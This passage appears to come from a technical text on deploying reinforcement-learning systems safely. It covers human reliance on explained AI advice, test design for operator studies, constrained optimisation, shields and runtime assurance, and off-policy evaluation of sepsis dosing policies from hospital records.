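| Advice is right (160) | Sound acceptance: 112 → 136 | Under-reliance: 48 → 24 |
| Advice is wrong (40) | Over-reliance: 16 → 28 | Sound rejection: 24 → 12 |

With the explanation, dispatchers follow the advice 164 times instead of 128, and their sound decisions rise from 136 to 148 (68% to 74%). A developer could present both increases as a success, even though the dispatchers also follow 70% of the wrong recommendations, up from 40%.

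Whether that trade is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes. If following a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 48 + 10 × 16 = 208 units to 24 + 10 × 28 = 304.

Whether the explanation helps also depends on how often the advice is wrong in service. If 20 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same error rates would give 294 + 80 = 374 units of harm without the explanation and 147 + 140 = 287 with it. At these error rates, the explanation reduces harm only if less than about 5% of the advice is wrong. A test report therefore has to give the two error rates separately, so that others can recalculate the result for their own conditions. Their results may still be optimistic, because people who rarely meet a wrong recommendation may check less carefully than people in a test.

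Two experiments outside RL found milder versions of this pattern, with explanations making people more willing to accept advice but no better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people used an AI's help to judge whether tutors had praised pupils properly. Written reasons reduced under-reliance on the AI but increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant words did not increase over-reliance.

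The sepsis simulation fits in the same table, with one difficulty. Doctors let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, an over-reliance rate of 17%. They also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe doses, but some of those refusals may have been good medical decisions, because a safe dose is not always the best one.

#### When doctors adapt the advice

People can also respond to advice in ways that fall between accepting and rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care doctors in the United States up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand, so the study had a standard for judging decisions, which the AI Clinician experiments lacked. The AI system compares the patient with similar past patients and ranks twelve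 combinations of fluid and vasopressor by predicted mortality; it is not an RL policy. The study varied the form of the advice but did not test explanations as such.

| Advice shown | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
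| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice improved decisions significantly compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came fairly close and did significantly better than the list of options to avoid. The advice was poor in these cases, and doctors who saw a single bad recommendation often moved to a neighbouring plan, such as the same vasopressor with less fluid. Those neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A few doctors wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient.

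A tester who recorded only "accepted" or "rejected", or who judged the system only by the quality of its recommendations, would have missed this. The result also complicates Miller's case for dropping recommendations, since doctors who saw a short list of options did no better than doctors who saw one treatment, and some found it frustrating to get conflicting options with similar confidence. But a list is only the first step in Miller's design, which then gives the evidence for and against each option.

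### What explanations of RL agents have helped people do

Explanations have worked better when the task is to understand an agent. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people recruited online to predict what a self-driving car would do next on a simulated motorway. Participants made predictions after watching four short clips, then did the same again with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person saw the explanation in one of four forms: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a short program.

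All four forms described the same small policy exactly, so any difference came from the presentation. People with the tree got about one more of the four questions right than people with either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a developer who chose the format by questionnaire would have picked the less effective one. The best format also depended on the reader, because people with little computing experience did relatively better with the simplified text. A person specified the car's policy, which fit into a tree three levels deep, so the ranking could be different for larger learned policies.

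Explanations can also help people compare agents. Amir and Amir's video highlights helped viewers pick the better of two Pac-Man agents, and Tambwekar and Gombolay cite a similar result for self-driving cars, where viewers saw what each policy did in a few critical situations.

People have found it harder to identify an agent's goal. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

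| Explanation | Correct goal | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, which fits the view that an action in a sequence makes sense only in light of what follows. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers with the description were little better than guessing. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right 21% of the time. Some participants found the task confusing, and each answered only four questions per method, so the exact percentages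 matter less than the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Evidence that explanations help people correct an agent is weaker. NetEase's engineers used attribution to find a programming error, and Delfosse and colleagues found a flawed Pong strategy by reading a tree, but neither case had a comparison group without the explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) used a stronger design, randomly assigning 70 people without AI expertise to see explanations or not, then measuring how accurately they recognised what had caused an agent to fail.

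People working with an agent in real time have less time to use its explanations. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested 38 people who cooked soup with an RL agent in a fast video game. The agent either announced its current task, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech, or made no announcements. The announcements had no significant effect on performance, and the spoken ones weakened people's sense of partnership with the agent. The groups were small and most players were used to games, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

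Fernandes and Sardinha also describe an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues. Novices performed better with short status messages, but experts performed worse with explanations, perhaps because reading them interrupted fluent play. An explanation that helps a trainee dispatcher might likewise slow down an experienced one.

Most of these tasks measure understanding, but operators also need to judge whether an action is right. For example, a dispatcher may be able to predict that the policy will open a breaker without knowing whether it should.

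### A test procedure

The grid dispatcher's explanation requirement ended with an acceptance test, which a team could carry out as follows.

1. Write down the pass mark before the first trial. For example, dispatchers must make more sound decisions with the explanation, follow no more wrong recommendations, and miss no more deadlines.
2. Recruit the people named in the requirement. Here that means dispatchers who work shifts, both new and experienced. Students or the system's own engineers may react differently, as the results for novices and experts suggest.
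3. Prepare cases with known answers. Simulate the outcome of every feasible option, and have dispatchers who will not take part score the options for risks that the simulator omits.
4. Make some of the recommendations wrong in ways that could really happen. A sensor reading might be out of date, or the reward might ignore a storm heading for Eastfield. Include moderate errors as well as glaring ones. Generate each explanation with the real method, so that dispatchers see what the system would show them after the same fault.
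5. Assign cases at random to three arms: no advice, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with its explanation. The last two arms isolate the effect of the explanation. The first shows whether the advice helps at all.
6. Score the quality of the final choice, including any plan the dispatcher devised or adapted. Report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.
7. Record the time to each decision and count every missed deadline as a failure. An explanation that improves judgement but takes the dispatcher past 14:03 has not helped.
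8. Tell participants afterwards which recommendations were wrong, so that the test does not distort their view of the real system. For a similar reason, Festor and colleagues told their doctors at the end that the advice had not come from a real AI.

A team with more participants could add an arm with a poor explanation. Nagendran and colleagues suggest combining safe and unsafe advice with good, poor and absent explanations, which makes six arms. They cite an experiment in which advice had more influence on people without medical training when it came with an explanation, good or bad. If dispatchers responded the same way, the explanation would be reassuring them rather than helping them judge the advice, even if the technical tests had found it faithful.

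#### How many people to recruit

The team should fix the sample size beforehand, because researchers who keep checking the results and stop when they look good will sometimes mistake luck for an effect. Suppose dispatchers follow 40% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, and a fall to 25% would justify the display. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly this many decisions on wrong advice:

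n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The first bracket depends on the significance level and the chance of detection. The second measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the difference the team wants to detect, so halving that difference would require about four times as many decisions.

Several decisions by one dispatcher also provide less information than the same number by different people, because a cautious dispatcher tends to be cautious each time. If each dispatcher handles four wrong recommendations and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number of decisions has to rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, to 194 in each arm. That requires 49 dispatchers per arm. By comparison, the eye-tracking analysis covered 19 doctors with two unsafe cases each, or 38 in all.

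If a grid company cannot spare 98 dispatchers to compare two arms, each dispatcher could work in both, with different cases in each, as the doctors did in the 2023 experiment. About 49 people would then be enough, and possibly fewer, because each person's decisions with and without the explanation can be compared. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each dispatcher needs 40 cases to see eight wrong ones, which takes two hours at three minutes a case. The order of the arms has to vary, because a dispatcher who learns from an early explanation that the system ignores storms will remember this in later cases without explanations.

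If the explanation fails the test, the team can revise it and test it again on new cases, or remove it from the dispatcher's screen. The system can still save the explanation for investigators, but the team would need to test it separately with them because they have more time and are trying to answer a different question.

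## Constrain the actions the policy may take

Whoever deploys a policy has to limit what it can do, because people still follow bad advice even when they are given good explanations. In the sepsis simulation, doctors let through about one unsafe dose in six. Understanding a policy also does not change it. The delivery vehicle's full-speed rule is easy to read, but following it still wrecks one vehicle in ten. Developers can set a limit during training, block dangerous actions while the system runs, or have a simpler controller take over.

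### Limit the expected cost

The delivery vehicle's choice of road depended on a crash penalty of 100, which somebody had to guess. A constrained Markov decision process replaces the guess with an explicit limit. Each step has a reward and a separate safety cost, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The aim is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, and d is the budget. If an episode is one trip and d is 0.02, the vehicle may crash on 2% of trips on average.

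Most algorithms for this problem put a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

They alternate between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the update. The price rises while the policy is over budget and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, can fall once the policy is safely under it. Without the crash penalty, the vehicle has these options:

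| Policy | Expected return | Crashes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Short road, full speed over the bridge | 14.30 | 0.10 |
| Short road, crawl over the bridge | 14.12 | 0.01 |
| Ring road | 11.14 | 0 |

When the penalty per crash is zero, the vehicle drives at full speed and its crash rate exceeds the limit by 0.08. If η is 10, each update adds 0.8 to the penalty, which reaches 2.4 after three updates. Crawling is the better choice whenever the penalty is above 2, because it gives up 0.18 of return to avoid 0.09 crashes. The vehicle therefore crawls, and its crash rate is 0.01 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 2 and the vehicle speeds up again. In the long run, it drives at full speed in one of every nine training rounds. Its average crash rate is exactly 2%, but if the developer saves the policy in a full-speed round, the deployed vehicle will crash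 on one trip in ten.

Such swings are a known weakness of the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, who used a standard engineering controller to make the penalty weight also respond to the violation's current size and rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a controller that also estimates the overall disturbance to the policy's costs and compensates for it, but tests it only in simulation.

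### Why an average limit permits rare disasters

A policy can meet its cost budget and still be dangerous. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. In a dosing system, those ten episodes could be ten patients with severe overdoses. The multiplier cannot correct this because it responds only to the average cost.

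Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes. In this example, it is 100 for the worst 10%. Tetteh and Fleming measured it for five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of episodes cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm kept its average cost at 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for other algorithms. Those algorithms exceeded the limit even on average cost.

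On a navigation task full of hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of tighter constraint, some of which penalised CVaR directly, but returns collapsed towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. On simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A team should therefore report CVaR alongside the average, and be prepared to find that it cannot train a policy that meets both the safety limit and the needs of the task.

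### Block dangerous actions with a shield

A shield blocks an action before the equipment carries it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought the idea to RL. A shield needs no access to the policy's inner workings, so it can protect an opaque network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by researchers who developed the method, describes how to build one:

1. Model the parts of the environment that matter for safety, and define the states that must never occur.
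2. Compute the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of reaching a forbidden state within h steps if the system takes the safest available action at every later step:

   risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min risk(s′, a′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A forbidden state has a risk of 1.
3. Choose a threshold ε, and allow only actions with a risk of ε or less.
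4. Enforce the limit with a pre-shield, which removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses, or a post-shield, which replaces a dangerous choice.
5. Define a fallback, such as braking or taking the least risky action, for states in which every action exceeds the threshold.

Suppose line 7 is overloaded again and a storm is approaching Eastfield. The forbidden state is an uncontrolled power cut in any district within six hours, and the threshold is 0.05.

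| Action | Policy's ranking | Risk | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker | 1 | 0.3 | Block |
| Start the battery, then use power stations | 2 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Switch off factories that are paid to accept this | 3 | 0.001 | Allow |

Opening the breaker leaves Eastfield on one line. The storm has a 30% chance of bringing that line down, and no later action could then prevent a power cut. With the battery, the overload has a 10% chance of continuing, and even the best response then has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of a power cut is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2%.

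The policy's reward still omits the danger to Eastfield, but the shield's definition of a forbidden state covers it. The shield rules out the breaker but allows both using the battery and switching off the factories, because the risk of each is below the threshold. The policy chooses the battery, although switching off the factories would be safer. A threshold of 0.01 would allow only switching off the factories. At 0.0005, no action would pass, and the fallback would apply.

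A very low threshold can make a system less useful. In one of the review's demonstrations, a simulated delivery drone had to fly in wind without hitting buildings. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour and earned less reward. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and learned faster than a drone with no shield.

### What the guarantee covers

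The threshold applies to each decision separately. The calculation checks whether the system can stay below the threshold from that point on, and ignores risks already taken. If the dispatcher's system accepts a 2% risk of a power cut in each of ten separate storms, the chance of at least one power cut is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that total risk can exceed the limit even within the period the limit is meant to cover.

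*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets that limit. Suppose a coin toss sends a vehicle down one of two roads, each road has an action that always causes a crash, and the limit is a 50% chance of crashing. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one of the roads meets the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always crashes. To stop the second policy, a shield must block the action on at least one road, and it then also interferes with the policy that takes the action only on that road, which meets the limit.

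Heck and colleagues offer shields that guarantee the total risk over a period of operation stays below a threshold. These shields become less restrictive as developers add records of past decisions, though they may need a great many records. An assessor should therefore ask whether a stated threshold applies to each decision or to a whole period of operation.

Any such guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model puts the chance of losing Eastfield's line at 3% instead of 30%, the shield will let the policy switch the breaker. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a few crashes during training on a simulated three-lane motorway, even with the shield's threshold set to zero, because the shield's model was slightly inaccurate. A shield also cannot correct a camera system that misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow.

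Models estimated from data can also understate risk. If vehicles cross an icy bridge 50 times without a crash, the estimated risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval runs up to about 7%. The upper end falls below 5% only after 72 crossings without a crash. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that assume the worst probabilities within such intervals. In simulations, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when data were limited. Agents with robust shields met it but collected less reward until more data were available, and the researchers could not construct robust shields from very few samples.

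They drew up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state from a simulator. A hospital could not collect that many samples for a rarely used dose. The intervals also account only for random sampling error, not for changes in the environment, such as ice that is more slippery this winter than last.

### Hand control to a simpler system

If engineers cannot compute the risk of every action, they can use runtime assurance, in which a monitor replaces the learned controller when conditions become unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority instead of completely verifying the controller.

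The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents versions built for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. A neural network normally controls the machine, but a monitor switches to a simple controller designed with classical methods if the machine's state becomes dangerous. The monitor can also switch if the network's output arrives too late. The network runs in a separate part of the computer, so a software fault or cyberattack there should not reach the safe controller.

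The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. For the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated a region of positions and speeds from which the safe controller can restore balance. The rover was too complicated for this calculation, so they set safety limits instead. Switching back and forth between controllers can itself make a machine unstable. A boiler's monitor might therefore take over at 9 bar but return control only below 8 bar.

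Runtime assurance works best when the system has a safe action to fall back on. A rover can stop, but abruptly stopping a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure could be as dangerous as giving the wrong dose. In intensive care, the fallback would probably have to be a standard treatment protocol and a call to a doctor.

### Explain why the shield blocked an action

When a shield imposes an action, the policy's values do not explain it, so the shield needs its own explanation. Shields are often huge tables that list the allowed actions in every state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the table with three levels of explanation.

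The first level is the tree that sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. The shield allows every action in a safe state and only some in a critical one. In a dangerous state, every action's risk exceeds the threshold, and in an unsafe state, the system has already broken the safety rule. The second level is a local tree, which gives the conditions that rule out actions in a critical state or explains why one action is the least risky in a dangerous state.

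If the user asks why an action is unsafe, the method shows the most likely ways that action could lead to disaster, even if every later action were as safe as possible. For example, if a vehicle at 3 metres keeps its speed towards an obstacle at 7 metres, it will reach 5 metres, where it will be too late to brake. For the breaker, the explanation would be that the storm brings down Eastfield's remaining line and 8,000 customers lose power.

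The researchers measured size by counting entries in the original table and nodes in each tree:

| Simulated task | Original shield | Whole shield as one tree | Tree that sorts states | Average local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Motorway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

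The tree that sorts states reproduces the shield's categories exactly, so the small size does not come from approximation. But some trees are much larger than average. On the two-lane motorway, one local tree had 81 nodes while the others stayed small. The trees also depend on people supplying useful measures, such as safe braking distance. The evaluation measured the number of nodes but not whether anyone understood the trees.

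#### Task value and risk in xSRL

*xSRL* explains a policy through two estimates for each action, one of future task reward and one of future safety cost. It trains both after the policy is finished, without needing access to the policy's internals. It then builds a graph in which each node is a group of similar states, labelled with its average reward and risk, and arrows show the usual actions. If the system has a separate safety policy, the arrows also show whether an action was a "task decision" or a "safety decision".

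The same risk estimate can trigger a shield, in which the safety policy replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Unlike the shield calculation above, this estimate comes from a trained network and assumes that the original policy will make the later choices, so it offers no formal guarantee.

Developers can also use the graph to look for weaknesses. When the researchers forced an agent to take harmful actions in half of the states that the graph marked as risky, its safety score fell by about 72%. They then added safety policies and repeated the attack to see which policy protected the agent best.

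In the user study, 270 students and online participants saw the two estimates alone, a graph without them, or the full xSRL explanation. They answered questions about what a simulated robot would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% |
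| Full xSRL explanation | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the graph. Adding the estimates made no difference for unprotected agents and gained less than four percentage points for protected ones. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study did not measure how people would have done without one. Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, which may have helped them pick the safer agent. The study used one navigation task and included no professional operators.

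The graphs were not very faithful either, correctly predicting the actions of protected agents only about a third of the time. For the agent that best withstood attack, the graph was right 59% of the time about whether the task policy or the safety policy was in charge. An operator's screen should take this information directly from the shield's log, which records every intervention exactly.

### When to tell the operator

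If a shield blocks dozens of actions an hour and reports each one, operators will probably start ignoring the messages. A message should interrupt them only when they can do something useful with it. The four state categories give a starting point:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The shield blocks an action, and the system has an acceptable alternative that changes nobody's plans | Log it for developers |
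| The shield blocks an action that the operator chose or had already approved | Tell the operator at once, and show the allowed options |
| Every action exceeds the threshold, or the safe controller takes over | Sound an alarm, before the fallback acts if there is time |
| The system has already broken the safety rule | Sound an alarm and show the emergency procedure |
| The shield blocks actions much more often than it did in testing | Warn the supervisor and developers that conditions or the policy may have changed |

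The alarm for dangerous states matters most because the operator may have options the model lacks. When every switching action is too risky, a dispatcher can still phone the neighbouring grid for help or warn a hospital to start its generators.

For line 7, the message might read: "The shield blocked the breaker. Risk of a power cut in Eastfield: 30%. Limit: 5%. Reason: storm forecast until 16:00. Recommended instead: battery (risk 2%). Decide by 14:07." The dispatcher could accept the battery, choose the factories, ask to see how the power cut might happen, or call for help.

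The dispatcher should also be able to correct the facts behind the block. If the storm has turned north since the last forecast, the dispatcher can enter the new forecast and have the system recalculate the risk. If the risk of opening the breaker falls to 1%, the shield will allow the action without any change to the safety limit. A button that overrides the shield would be quicker, but a hurried dispatcher could use it just as easily when the shield was right. The system still needs an override, because the dispatcher cannot correct every model error by editing a fact. Requiring a second person to approve the override, and recording the reason, would make careless use less likely.

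## Evaluate the policy before it acts in the world

A shield can stop a dosing policy from ordering an overdose, but patients might still do worse on the doses the shield permits than on the ones their doctors would have chosen. A hospital has to check this before using the policy to treat anyone. Grid engineers can test a new policy on a model of their network because they know the equations for power flow. Nobody has equally good equations for a patient with sepsis, so medical researchers usually use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from records of what doctors did.

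*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies on historical records alone, two used a simulator, and three tested their policies prospectively in people.

### Estimate a policy's value from old decisions

Some patients in the records happened to get the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Importance sampling estimates the policy's value mainly from them, giving each patient a weight. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use this version:

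wᵢ = Π [ π(aₖ | sₖ) / π_b(aₖ | sₖ) ]

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the new policy would take the action the doctor took at step k, and π_b(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that doctors take it in that state. The product runs over all decisions for patient i, and Gᵢ is that patient's return. Sun and Tang give 100 points for survival and 0 for death, so V is an estimated survival rate in per cent.

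Suppose the policy always recommends a single action, and doctors choose that action half the time at each of ten decisions. If a patient's doctors depart from the recommendations even once, that patient gets zero weight in the estimate. The chance that a record matches all ten recommendations is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about ten of 10,000 patients count. If eight of those ten survived, the estimated survival rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. That range is too wide for a hospital to tell whether the policy is very good or very bad.

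Sun and Tang therefore report an effective sample size alongside each estimate:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With ten equal weights and 9,990 zeros, the effective sample size is ten. More decisions per patient make it smaller. The patients' records cover up to 80 hours, which is 20 steps of four hours or 80 steps of one hour. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time at each step, 12% of records would match the policy throughout 20 steps, but only about 1 in 4,600 would match it throughout 80. Shorter steps would probably raise the agreement rate, because doctors often leave a dose unchanged for hours, but the weights still tend to become more uneven.

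Sun and Tang use more of the records by treating the policy as if it followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and copied the doctors the other 10%. In the example above, a match multiplies a patient's weight by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1 instead of 0. The effective sample size rises from about 10 to about 26. This helps a little, but the estimate now describes the softened policy, which nobody intends to use.

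The doctors' probabilities are themselves estimates. If doctors chose an action 50% of the time for some group of patients but the model estimates 40%, each ratio is 1.25 times its correct value. These errors multiply, so over ten steps, patients in that group get about nine times the weight they should.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the long products. It trains a model to predict the reward after each recorded action, then trains it again to predict

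r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where Q is the previous round's estimate and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take next. After enough rounds, the estimates cover the whole course of treatment. A record can contribute even if the doctor later departed from the policy. But if no doctor ever gave the dose π(s′) to a similar patient, its value is an extrapolation, and nothing in the final number gives that away. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* names the same difficulty: when a learned policy differs greatly from what clinicians do, its evaluation deserves little confidence. Unfortunately, those are also the policies with the most room to improve on current care.

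### What more records cannot fix

Both methods assume that the data include everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Suppose doctors give a high dose to patients who look worst at the bedside but don't record how they look. Among patients with identical charts, 60% survive on the high dose and 80% on the low one. A policy that always chose the low dose would seem to save 20 lives in 100, even if the dose made no difference. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says this assumption rarely holds and recommends treating most such outputs as hypotheses rather than prescriptions.

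Preparing the data can also remove information. Suppose half the patients who share a certain record have fluid in their lungs, but the dataset omits this. Doctors gave extra fluid to half the patients with fluid in their lungs and half of those without, and 60% of patients survived whether or not they received it. A new policy checks the lungs and gives extra fluid only to patients whose lungs are clear. If extra fluid helps those patients and harms the others, survival under the policy could be as high as 100%. If the effects are reversed, it could be as low as 20%. Both possibilities fit the records, and more records with the same omission would not show which is true.

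Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that for a single decision, the data determine a policy's value only if the ratio π/π_b for each action is the same for all patients who share a record. In the example, the ratio for giving fluid is 2 for patients with clear lungs and 0 for the rest, so this condition fails. If two policies treat the merged patients identically and differ only elsewhere, the data may still determine the exact difference between their values, even though they determine neither value.

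Some evidence suggests that the sepsis records hold little information about treatment effects. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, note that retrospective estimates showed lower mortality under learned policies, while studies with clinicians suggested that the recommendations were often spurious. They tested whether knowing a doctor's action helps predict how the severity of a patient's illness will change. In preliminary results, it made no significant difference. A better model might reveal an effect, but until one does, a large predicted gain in survival looks suspicious.

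### How time windows distort the records

Hospital staff take readings and change doses at irregular times, so the AI Clinician's developers divided each stay into four-hour windows. Others copied them, and 11 of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used four-hour windows. Each window gets one summary of the patient's condition and one action, and researchers have to decide which summary to pair with which action.

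Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 09:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 09:15, and the pressure has recovered by noon. If the researcher pairs the summary for 08:00 to 12:00 with the dose for the same window, the state includes almost three hours of recovery that the drug may have caused. The policy then learns to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is already recovering. An evaluation on the same records also uses these later readings, which a doctor deciding at 09:15 would not have. Tang and others examine this error in *Off by a Beat*, a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*.

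The usual remedy is to shift the pairing by one step. Sun and Tang pair what is known at the end of one window with the treatment given in the next, so readings up to noon are paired with doses given between noon and 16:00.

This stops the leak but can reverse cause and effect, as Frost and colleagues point out. The dose at 09:15 now goes with the readings from 04:00 to 08:00, when the pressure was normal. The fall in pressure at 09:00 appears in the next summary, so it looks like a result of the drug.

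To find out how common such reversals are, Frost and colleagues searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions at a Massachusetts hospital for high glucose readings followed by more insulin, or low readings followed by less. Grouping the data into time windows reversed the apparent order of cause and effect in over 70% of these pairs, and the share rose with wider windows. This happens because a reading and the response to it often fall in the same window. Staff responded to high glucose after a median of 14 minutes, and a 14-minute gap that starts at a random moment falls entirely within a one-hour window about 77% of the time and within a four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging the readings in each window also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, since a high and a low reading can average to a normal one.

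#### A simulated trial of resampled data

Frost and colleagues then measured how these distortions affect a policy, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests. An RL agent, standing in for a competent but imperfect clinician, set insulin rates for virtual patients at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. This produced a dataset in which the true timings were known.

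The researchers made three altered copies of the dataset. In one, they turned every dose into a series of separate ten-minute decisions. In the other two, they averaged the data over two-hour or four-hour windows, with the one-step shift. They trained two offline RL algorithms and a simple imitator on each version, then tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients not used in training.

| Training data | Result when decision times were irregular | Prediction from fitted Q-evaluation |
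|---|---|---|
| True timings | Both RL algorithms clearly beat the stand-in clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Ten-minute decisions | One algorithm improved modestly on the clinician | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour windows | No policy beat the clinician | Much too high |
| Four-hour windows | Every policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with true timings | Much too high |

For the two windowed versions, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. It failed because it used the same distorted records as the training. A policy that exploits a false pattern scores well on any data that contain the pattern. A hospital with these estimates would have had apparently strong evidence for trialling a policy that was worse than its existing care.

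The ten-minute version failed for a different reason. It contains no reversed events, but a policy trained on it learns to expect a chance to correct the dose every ten minutes. On a ward where the next decision may be two hours away, a dose meant to be brief keeps running.

The size of the loss may not carry over to sepsis. The simulator has only a few inputs, and its clinician returned at random times, whereas real doctors tend to return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The reversals, though, came from real hospital data.

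#### Keep the real times

The most direct solution is to record how long each decision lasted. A semi-Markov decision process lets the gap between decisions vary, and the training target becomes

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision, r is the discounted reward collected in between, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If γ is 0.99 per ten minutes, a decision that lasts an hour discounts the future by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) adapts three standard algorithms in this way and applies them to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The one designed for offline data held up best when records were few or noisy. The idea has been slow to spread: only one of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

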